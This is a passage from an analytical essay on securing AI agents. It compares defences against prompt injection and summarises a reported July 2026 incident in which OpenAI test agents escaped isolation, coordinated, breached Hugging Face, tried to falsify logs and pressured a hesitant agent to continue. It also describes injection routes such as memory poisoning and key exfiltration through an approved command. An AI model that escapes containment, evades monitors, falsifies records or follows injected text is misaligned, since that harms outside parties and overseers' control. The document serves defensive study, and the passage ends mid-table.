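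A hijacked planner in Trinity cannot carry out a forbidden action, but it can choose any permitted one. Trinity is weaker than CaMeL at preventing steps unrelated to the request, because it relies on a model that attackers can reach. In return, its planner can change the plan in response to new information. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for such a system, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% wrong refusals and a loss of less than 10% in completed tasks, but they report no measurements. In banking, FIDES's loss in completed tasks was far greater than 10%, though it used a different design and an older model.

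Jiang and colleagues designed PerMIT for agents that remember things between sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which text hidden in a document or website caused the app to store an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent every conversation to the attacker's server. Separating the planner from the reader does not help if the planner later reads such an instruction as one of the user's own preferences.

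In PerMIT, only values that the user has typed or approved at a confirmation gate count as trusted. The agent handles all other outside data through references it cannot read. Jiang and colleagues proved that no other value can reach a sensitive tool, and that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. They checked both theorems in Lean for a single user. They observed no successful attacks in tests with Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks on memory.

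The theorems assume that the gate's decisions are correct. PerMIT lets a person, a language model or both operate the gate, and a model that decides alone is in the TCB. Approvals also persist, so once a user has approved an address for the email tool, the agent may use it in later emails on any subject without asking again.

### Who writes the policy

All these designs enforce the policy as written, even if it is a bad one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its list of exempt commands wrongly included `ping`, which tests whether a server responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a researcher hid an instruction in a code file, which led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the server name it gave to `ping`. The approval mechanism worked as specified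 and let the command run, and looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker.

Agents make policies harder to write because each request needs different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on item 745 in a project tracker. The agent should be able only to open that item and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write. Nobody will write a policy by hand for every request. If a language model derives the policy from the user's words, the property depends on that model, even if ordinary software enforces the policy.

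CaMeL's programs at least let someone check a plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, translates the program into a diagram of its possible steps, then uses a model checker to test every path through the diagram against a set of rules. Their rules for a security team require the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, and to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes.

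The second rule requires the ticket to be closed eventually. A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce such a rule, but a check of the whole program can, because it rejects any plan with a path on which the ticket stays open. If a plan fails, the model checker returns the offending path and the planner tries again. The translation simplifies loops, so the checker also rejects some safe plans. People still have to choose the rules, and the planner's description of a step may not match what the tool does when it runs.

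### Whether the model belongs in the TCB

Bhattarai and Vu hold that preventing unauthorized actions requires deterministic boundaries outside the model. Their best argument is that authority depends on who wrote an instruction, and the text contains no unforgeable proof of who wrote it. Even a perfectly aligned model could not tell a genuine instruction from a perfect imitation. Attackers exploited the same problem in databases by typing commands into web forms, and engineers solved it by sending commands and data separately.

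They also state a theorem that every learned way of telling commands from data can be fooled with nonzero probability. They only sketch the proof, and the theorem does not establish how large that probability is. It supports the claim that training gives no guarantee, but not the claim that trained models fail often.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which Christodorescu and most of the same colleagues published in May 2026, similarly argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted. Their earlier paper had described the model as a central part of the TCB in many current agents. The new paper says the TCB should instead contain the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the reference monitor and any labels. It accepts that a well-behaved model helps the other defences, provided that security does not rest on the model alone.

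The survey *SoK* counts the model's weights and system prompt as part of the TCB, but it also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking. These statements are compatible because they concern different threats. Outside text can mislead a model that nobody has tampered with, and rules can limit the damage. But someone who alters the weights or the system prompt can redirect everything the agent does within its permissions, and a permission check will not detect this. This is the best reason to include the weights in the TCB, and it applies to CaMeL's planner as well.

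Some designs exclude models from the TCB but still let security decisions depend on them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) excludes all language models and classifiers, but acknowledges that some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may depend on a classifier. If a wrong classification can release a secret, the classifier is in the TCB for keeping that secret.

AI companies have combined fixed rules with defences that rely on the model's own judgement. Google's 2025 account of its approach to agent security calls for both. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes training models to give more weight to instructions from the operator and user than to text from tools. OpenAI's 2025 browsing agent also asked users to confirm steps such as purchases. The best reason to combine the two is that training gives a model some resistance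 to attack on every task, including the to-do list that CaMeL cannot plan for, while a fixed rule protects only against what its author foresaw.

Training a model to resist attacks and enforcing fixed rules may also work better together than two LLM judges, which tend to miss the same actions. The model responds to a text's content, while the interpreter checks its source, so wording that fools the model does not help an attack pass the interpreter's check.

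The remaining disagreement is about tasks that fixed rules cannot cover. Bhattarai and Vu would restrict the agent to a list of permitted actions and accept that it sometimes refuses legitimate work. A company that relies on training for these tasks accepts a failure rate instead. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a rate of 1.5% for Fable 5 without CaMeL. At that rate, an agent facing 100 independent attacks would have a 78% chance of obeying at least one. That may be tolerable if the worst result is an unwanted calendar entry, but it is hardly tolerable if the agent can transfer money.

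## Monitors around the whole agent, and the human who approves

CaMeL and similar designs rebuild the agent's internals. A company cannot do this to a closed commercial agent, and where it can, it has to recheck the protection whenever the agent's software changes. These designs also cover only declared tools. A coding agent can write and run a script that opens files and contacts servers without making any declared tool calls.

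A second kind of design does not change the agent. It treats the model, its tools, its memory and every program it starts as one untrusted unit, and checks whatever leaves that unit.

### Holding an action until more is known

*Kairos* runs an unmodified coding agent in a small virtual machine with three channels to the outside. A file channel gives the agent access to the user's working folder. A network channel sends all traffic through a proxy, which decrypts it for inspection. A control channel carries the user's task in and the agent's answer out. A monitor on the host machine checks every file change and network request, whether a tool call or a script caused it.

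Suppose the agent is setting up a software project and follows a guide it found online. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits a change to the code. Plenty of projects use hooks, so a monitor that refuses them all will break ordinary work, while one that allows them all will sometimes leave a malicious script in the project. Kairos can postpone the decision:

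1. The monitor puts the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see.
2. The agent carries on, and its next commit runs the hook.
3. The hook tries to send the user's private key to a stranger's server, and the monitor's policy refuses the request.
4. A reviewer, which may be a person or a language model, reads the record of these events and discards the hook. The user's real folder never contained it.

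The monitor can also hold back a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply in the meantime. This doesn't work when the agent needs the real reply, such as a web page, so the monitor has to decide on those requests before sending them. If the reviewer refuses a held action, the monitor tells the agent, whose memory still contains the stand-in reply.

Schneider's proof concerned monitors that can only stop a program. Such monitors have to judge each step as it happens, but Kairos can wait until just before an action becomes irreversible, when there is often more evidence.

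Most actions never reach the reviewer because the policy decides them. It refuses an action if an explicit rule forbids it, such as a rule against deleting a project's history, and the reviewer cannot overturn the refusal. It allows an action if the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient, came from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. For example, a request that contains only public data is sent without review if the address came from the user's own instructions, but needs the reviewer's approval if the address came from an email.

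### What confinement guarantees

Kairos assumes that the three channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider does not help the attacker. Under these assumptions, every action with an outside effect passes through the monitor, cannot become irreversible until the monitor releases it, and is never observed outside if the monitor refuses it. This holds whether the action results from a prompt injection, a back door in the model or an ordinary mistake. The first assumption is a strong one, since agents do escape from environments meant to confine them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

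Confinement gives the monitor the chance to stop a harmful action, but a monitor that released everything would also satisfy it. *Kairos* uses "authorization" for the separate property that the monitor releases only what it should. To enforce authorization, the monitor has to recognize secrets and trusted values, which it does by comparing text. An agent that spells a password backwards could therefore send it to any address the user has named, so Kairos has to assume that the agent never disguises data on purpose. By the misbehaviour test, the model is inside the TCB for authorization, although it is outside the TCB for confinement.

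The Kairos team measured authorization on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the reviewer.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos without a reviewer, refusing all doubtful actions | No measurable difference from the next row | 42.7% | 34.7% |
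| Kairos with a reviewer | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Adding the reviewer doubled the share of completed tasks with no measurable loss of security. However, about 17 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with one against CaMeL. If the agent makes payments, the additional successful attacks may matter more than the extra completed tasks.

Kairos did less well against adaptive attacks. In a test with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, a program rewrote each attack over six rounds, and 8.8% eventually succeeded, compared with 52.4% without protection. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The reviewer then treated the attacker's text in the document as the user's wishes. The program's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who knows how the reviewer decides could probably do better.

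The monitor adds about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each network request. Without an attack, the reviewer makes the models process about 18% more text. The monitor disrupts long tasks more. On AgentDyn, the benchmark of tasks that nobody can plan in advance, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks during an attack, compared with 55.5% without protection. Later steps often needed the result of an action that the monitor was still holding.

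None of the attack tests involved the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside a program, so the team wrote an adapter that passed each tool's name and inputs to the monitor. At a real boundary, the monitor receives only file changes and network requests, which give its policy less information. The attack figures therefore measure how well the policy and the reviewer perform, probably under favourable conditions, and are no evidence that the confinement works.

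### Three declared TCBs

Other designs also treat the agent's model as untrusted but draw the boundary in different places. Agent libOS sends the agent's actions through a runtime written in Python. AgentKernel puts an operating-system layer around the agent, which reaches its model, tools and storage through three adapters.

The third design deals with a problem that arises between checks. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a case in which a policy approves a payment to "merchant 9", but a later component that should look up the merchant's bank account substitutes the attacker's and signs the result. The final check finds a valid signature and a permitted type of action, so the money goes to the attacker. The paper's system requires a trusted directory to confirm that the account belongs to merchant 9, and requires similar evidence for every security-relevant change between the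 user's original permission and the final action.

| Design | What it declares as trusted | Is a language model inside? | What it says it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | The runtime and its add-on modules, the Python interpreter, the database and its administrators, the operating system, the services that carry out actions, and the person who approves them | No | Hostile text changing the agent's plan; harmful actions within the agent's permissions; a recipient passing data on |
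| AgentKernel | A registry of agent identities, the local kernel, the three adapters, the part of the operating system that enforces access lists, and the cryptography | Not in the declared list, but the limitations section places two classifiers inside | Actions that bypass the adapters; errors by the classifiers; poor decisions that the policy allows |
| CONTINUITY | The issuers of permissions and evidence, their keys, the rules, the verifier, and the components that carry out final actions | No | False statements from a trusted source; a person approving a misleading request; leaks through permitted text |

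Code size is a poor guide to how much must be trusted in each design. CONTINUITY's core has only 1,523 lines, but it also relies on every directory that supplies evidence. In *Agent libOS*, switching on the graphical interface adds that whole program and the third-party packages it uses to the TCB.

*AgentKernel* includes no language model in its declared TCB, but its limitations section says that its two language-model classifiers, one for inputs and one for actions, are inside the TCB. The two descriptions are consistent if they refer to different properties. Before a tool starts, the kernel installs a list of the files and addresses the tool may use. The operating system enforces this list even if a classifier is wrong, so the classifiers are outside the TCB for this restriction. They are in the TCB for the broader property that the agent acts only as the user intended.

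All of AgentKernel's guarantees also fail if the agent has another path to its tools, such as an old access key. The paper leaves ruling this out to whoever deploys the system, and suggests automated checks for open files and connections that bypass the adapters.

Most of the evidence for these designs concerns whether the code enforces its own rules. Zheng and Yang, who founded a security company, generated 2,560 attacks, and none caused a harmful effect in their complete system. The best of the incomplete systems they compared let through 65.6% of the attacks. It checked the policy and the final action but not the steps between. They ran no language model and warn that the result does not estimate the risk of real attacks. When they gave the simulated agent a path around the final check, 24 of the 128 types of attack worked. *AgentKernel* reports no measurements.

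### A permitted action with a harmful purpose

A monitor at the boundary can check what an action affects, but not why the agent is taking it. As *AgentKernel* points out, the operating system cannot distinguish a file write based on sound reasoning from one based on a false memory that an attacker planted.

A user asks a coding agent that is allowed to push changes to a company's code repository to repair the login page and push the result. A malicious comment in the code causes the agent to add a second change, which lets one account log in with any password. The push goes to the right server with the right credentials and contains no secrets. Kairos would probably release it, because the destination came from the user and the repository is permitted to receive the company's code.

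Agent libOS has more information about the action. It treats a push as a separate type of operation, tied to one configured repository, and checks whether the data may go there. According to *Agent libOS*, permission to use the repository is not enough to push a secret to it. But these checks don't assess whether the code is good, so the altered login page would pass. They also don't cover every push, because any other program the agent may run can call Git, the version-control software, with the user's authority.

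In this example every confinement guarantee holds, but the company still ends up with a back door in its product. Finer permissions can help. The company could let the agent push only to a separate branch of the code, and let only people merge that branch into the product. A monitor can enforce this rule by checking branch names. Whoever reviews the merge then has to judge the purpose of the change, so that person is in the TCB for the property that no back door reaches the product.

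### The approver as a reference monitor

A person who confirms an agent's actions has the same job as a reference monitor, which must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Software can ensure that the person is always asked, as long as it checks at the point where the action takes place. Agent libOS compares its runtime with a simple confirmation step built around the tools. In scripted tests, 20 of the 64 actions that went ahead with the simple step were unauthorized, compared with none of the 119 that went ahead with the full runtime.

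An attacker cannot reprogram an approver but can influence what the approver reads. If the agent writes its own explanations, a hijacked agent can describe the theft of a database as a backup. Agent libOS therefore builds the description from the operation itself. It ties the approval to that operation and checks again before running it, so the agent cannot substitute another. An approval also cannot give the agent a permission it lacks. These precautions keep the description accurate, but the approver still has to understand it.

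Nobody can verify a person the way the seL4 team verified its kernel, so the only evidence comes from measuring how people behave. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company had earlier put the figure at about 93%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

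Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and paid testers may be less careful than employees protecting their own data. But even if employees rejected twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost three quarters of them.

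The decline during a session puts two of the requirements in conflict when the monitor is a person, because each check becomes less reliable as the approver has more actions to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes how users avoid it. Some run the agent in a sandbox, which they have to configure for each new capability. Others turn off all permission requests, just as the designers of the F-16 system feared pilots would turn off the guard.

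### Fewer confirmations, in better places

Asking a person to approve fewer actions can stop more of the dangerous ones, even if some dangerous actions then go ahead without review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If a person has to confirm all 1,000 and stops 5% of the dangerous ones, they stop 0.5 on average. Now suppose a policy approves 950 actions automatically and sends the person the other 50, including 8 of the dangerous ones. If the person now stops 17% of the dangerous actions they review, they stop about 1.4 on average. At these rates, asking less often stops more dangerous actions as long as the person still reviews more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them.

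Stopping 1.4 out of 10 is still a poor result, so requests also have to become easier to judge. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible because a plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, and users are better placed than any monitor to judge whether that is what they wanted. But the evidence is indirect, because people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

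An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. AgentKernel checks for this only afterwards, by comparing the plan with a record of what the agent did. CaMeL avoids the problem because its interpreter runs the program exactly as the planner wrote it.

Kairos suggests asking for confirmation at another point, just before a group of held actions becomes irreversible. In the hook example, a reviewer given an ordinary permission request would decide whether the agent may write a certain file. A reviewer in Kairos also learns that the file later tried to send a private key to a stranger. Reviewers also have fewer decisions to make, because in AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, the policy released 83% of the actions. The team tested only language models as reviewers, so it is unknown how well people would do with this record.

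### Automated approval

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier that decides whether each action may run. If the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks, the user eventually gets a permission request. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans, but large enterprise customers still have to switch it on.

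Published error rates for the classifier vary widely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier test by Anthropic, which used real cases of the agent overstepping its task. Machine Heart describes a separate stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios from software operations.

| Test | Who approves | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in coding sessions | People | 86% |
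| Commands planted in coding sessions | Auto mode | 11% |
| Real cases of the agent overstepping | Auto mode | 17% |
| Ambiguous scenarios from software operations | Auto mode | 81% |

The classifier did far better than people on the planted commands, and its accuracy did not decline in long sessions. The ambiguous scenarios were much harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it lacks information about the surrounding systems. Many of the risky changes were file edits that bypassed the classifier, which is a failure of complete mediation, so better judgement would not have prevented all of these misses.

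Wrong refusals were rare in Anthropic's earlier test. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about four in every thousand.

A company could keep the classifier and still ask a person about every action, but it would interrupt its staff thousands of times for a small gain. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 11%. If people's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, people would stop 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, which would reduce the misses to about 9.5%. They would stop fewer if the same commands tend to fool both people and the classifier.

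A language model that approves actions is in the TCB for any harm that its approval can cause. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, and an attacker can practise on a copy of it far more easily than on a person. Kairos limits the damage by letting the reviewing model decide only doubtful cases, so a rule against deleting a project's history holds even if an attacker completely controls the model's answers. Anthropic recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment, where a wrong approval can do less damage.

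Anthropic also describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", according to Resilient Cyber. Someone approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon is not reviewing it carefully. A company is more likely to get careful review if it asks for approval of only a few decisions, such as merging code into a product or deleting a database, and gives the reviewer time to read and a description that the agent did not write. It can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a dangerous change and counting how many of them stop it.

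## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The guarantees of a design like Kairos hold only if the monitor watches every exit available to the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found an unmonitored exit, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Two detailed accounts of the breach appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and excluded its safeguards and its response to the breach from the investigation, so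 almost everything known about those comes from OpenAI.

### What isolation depended on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolation to enforce two safety properties: no agent could communicate with another, and no agent could reach the internet.

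Each agent worked in its own container, an environment that separates one program from the rest of the machine. Network controls outside the container limited the agent's connections. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they could reach a shared internal server, and their isolation also depended on that server. By the misbehaviour test, the server was in the TCB for both properties. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still called the environment "highly isolated".

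The network controls worked at least once, on 9 July, when they blocked a connection attempt by an agent that had already taken control of the machine running its container. The agent still reached the internet by a route those controls did not cover, so isolation failed for lack of complete mediation.

### From the first message to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
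|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the server (from 12 May) and reached the internet (26 May) | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
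| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI reports no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 19–21 July | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | A security tool raised an alarm; OpenAI stopped the tests, recognized its part in the breach and disclosed it |

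OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

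The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Many of the agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI first said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get solutions, but METR concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

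No protective layer at OpenAI is known to have detected or stopped the breach while it was happening. OpenAI's alarm on 19 July came almost eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face ended it, because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but could not find out why.

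### Isolation failed twice

After the outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and started using the server again. Agents were back on the internet within about a day after the tests resumed, much as attackers in the 1970s kept breaking into operating systems that had been repaired. The repairs made the server somewhat more trustworthy, but the agents' isolation still depended on it.

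OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own timeline makes the failure of isolation look less rare. Agents used the server as a message board in May and June, and started again two days after the rebuild erased their messages. On 19 July, a different internal model regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### Nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning

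A model of this kind writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts. OpenAI already had monitors that read this text for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on staff members' coding work. It was not running them on these tests, so this layer of defence was absent.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, since a test cannot measure what a model is able to do if filters block it. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts people, because it could have checked every agent's reasoning without changing the scores.

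One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems, and METR found that agents often recognized they were doing something unintended.

### Incident response had the evidence

The security tools worked as a layer of defence in June, but the on-call staff overruled them. The staff connected the alarm to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and still let the run continue.

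In July, OpenAI treated the outage as an ordinary server security fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had noticed such activity in late May. OpenAI has not explained why the warning never reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

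Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the July breach, because the breach began in tests that OpenAI launched later. OpenAI might have prevented it by also finding out why agents could talk to each other before running any more tests.

### The models' restraint mostly gave way

METR studied 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began and found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. But one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

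Nearly all of the hundreds of agents were copies of one model, and they influenced each other, so their chances of refusing were not independent. In one case, an agent hesitated because it thought the next step was unauthorized, and another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task can fall to less than 1% of the original level when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product. Even if the result holds, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700. Seven might have been enough for the July breach, because single agents made the most important discoveries and shared them with the rest through the message board.

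### What the failures had in common

The layers failed partly through shared causes, as in the common-cause failures that nuclear engineers study. Because OpenAI ran these agents as internal research, they had no filters, no monitoring of their reasoning and none of the instructions that steer its commercial products. These gaps were tolerable only if isolation held, so OpenAI's defence in depth amounted to little more than a single layer.

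The faulty isolation had also weakened the models' restraint. OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, while agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet. In some training tasks, agents received a reward after probing or breaking into the systems around them, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run. If OpenAI had acted on the warnings in May, it might therefore have improved both the isolation and the models' restraint.

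### Would the monitor have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. The monitor could have taken about two days to flag their openly suspicious reasoning and still given a day's warning.

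But OpenAI published no test results for the claim, and METR did not examine it. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this type of behaviour for its review of past training runs. If the current monitor benefited from the same work, its success on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how well it would detect the next incident, which may look different.

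A monitor that shares the dispositions of the agents it watches may excuse what they do. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts, and found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view. In one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. This is only indirect evidence about monitors, because METR had asked the model to analyse the transcripts, not to flag misbehaviour.

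Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found at least one faked action in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases it found were small trials. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means only that no agent altered a log after it was written. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had an advantage over one that read only actions. Monitors will keep that advantage only while models continue to write down what they intend.

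False alarms may also lead staff to start dismissing alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one agent in 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms in a test with 20,000 agents. OpenAI has not published its monitor's false alarm rate.

The claim's largest gap is that an alarm cannot stop a breach by itself. OpenAI received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the test continued. An earlier warning in July would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently.

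### When the settings are wrong

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed tests in 2026 that had gone wrong, but theirs failed because of misconfiguration. In those tests, the trusted element was the configuration, like the policy author's list of internal addresses in the office-agent example. The cases at Meta and Google involved the same outside tester. A tester that prepares environments for several companies can repeat the same mistake at each, so its settings are a possible common cause of failures across the industry.

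OpenAI's report warns that agents may find a single wrong setting in an otherwise perfect environment, and that such gaps often arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks dangerous to the person making it. Checking the configuration once is therefore not enough. A tester can check it before every run by trying to reach forbidden systems from inside the environment and refusing to start if any attempt succeeds. This takes little effort and can catch wrong settings, but it would not reveal a flaw that nobody yet knows about.

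### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym, removed the shared server from the test environment and locked away the research model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that it had slowed its work on larger models, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It gave two reasons, the breach and the possible dangers of Astra, its next model. Its lasting changes, some of them still in progress at the time of the report, affect all four layers:

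- **Isolation:** High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind two separate sets of network controls. Automated tests regularly check whether the controls work.
- **Monitoring:** Monitors now read the models' reasoning during training and testing of frontier models. OpenAI wants them to cover every task in which a model can use tools.
- **Incident response:** The most serious alarms page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.
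- **Restraint:** Models receive more training against unauthorized actions, and OpenAI is setting thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves during training.

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Staff must now have a reason to let a test continue. The rule will be hardest to follow when alarms are frequent and a pause would delay an important model. OpenAI has not said how often staff have paused work because of it.

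The new layers are not fully independent either. OpenAI uses its own models to monitor the agents' reasoning and to search its systems for weaknesses, and the agents under test are its models too. If related models overlook the same things, the monitor may fail to recognize when an agent exploits a weakness that the security tests missed. High-risk agents can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, so the TCB for keeping them off the internet now includes that service.

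## OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI repaired its layers of protection one at a time. On 28 September 2026, it proposed a rule for all of them together. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a laboratory should have to explain in writing, ideally in a safety case, why its protections are good enough before it continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

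*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, nuclear power, aviation and medicine among the industries that use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

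OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or customers. Read strictly, the guidelines also exclude tests like the one in July, although some of the measures, such as tamper-proof records of what agents do, cover tests too.

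### How the argument is built

A safety case has one main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. For a training run, the main claim might be that continuing carries an acceptably small risk of the model harming anyone outside the laboratory. OpenAI wants the supporting argument to cover three parts.

| Part | What it must establish | Evidence OpenAI asks for |
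|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run does not teach the model to cheat, deceive or attack | Reviews of the training tasks by people and AI agents; scoring that penalizes attempts to exploit a test; checks on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested |
| Containment | A model that tries to get out cannot | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, the machines that host it and every service the model can reach, using versions of the model saved during training |
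| Monitoring | If the model misbehaves, someone stops it before it does harm | A live monitor that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour; urgent alerts with a deadline, after which the run pauses automatically |

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on the proposal, another member of staff then looks for gaps in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of these leaders can veto the run.

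In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises developers to rank defeaters by how likely they are to be valid, how much they would weaken the argument and how much effort it would take to resolve them.

On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published the proposal, a model in training used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The mistake would have been a defeater for a safety case written the day before, because the case's containment claim would have been false despite the work since July. The guidelines therefore require a plan for pausing every run whose safety case might be invalidated by a newly discovered flaw.

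### When several legs rest on one assumption

Engineers call each separate argument for the same claim a leg. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether different arguments can strengthen confidence in a claim, as different programs are supposed to strengthen a system. A second leg adds little if both rest on the same doubtful assumption.

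A simple model shows how little. Let *s* be the chance that an assumption behind every leg is false, and let each leg also have a chance *a* of being unsound for reasons of its own. With *n* legs, the chance that none of them supports the claim is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*ⁿ

The run may still be harmless in that case, but the laboratory has no good reason to think so. The table sets *a* at 10%.

| Legs | No shared assumption | 5% doubt about a shared assumption | 20% doubt about a shared assumption |
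|---|---|---|---|
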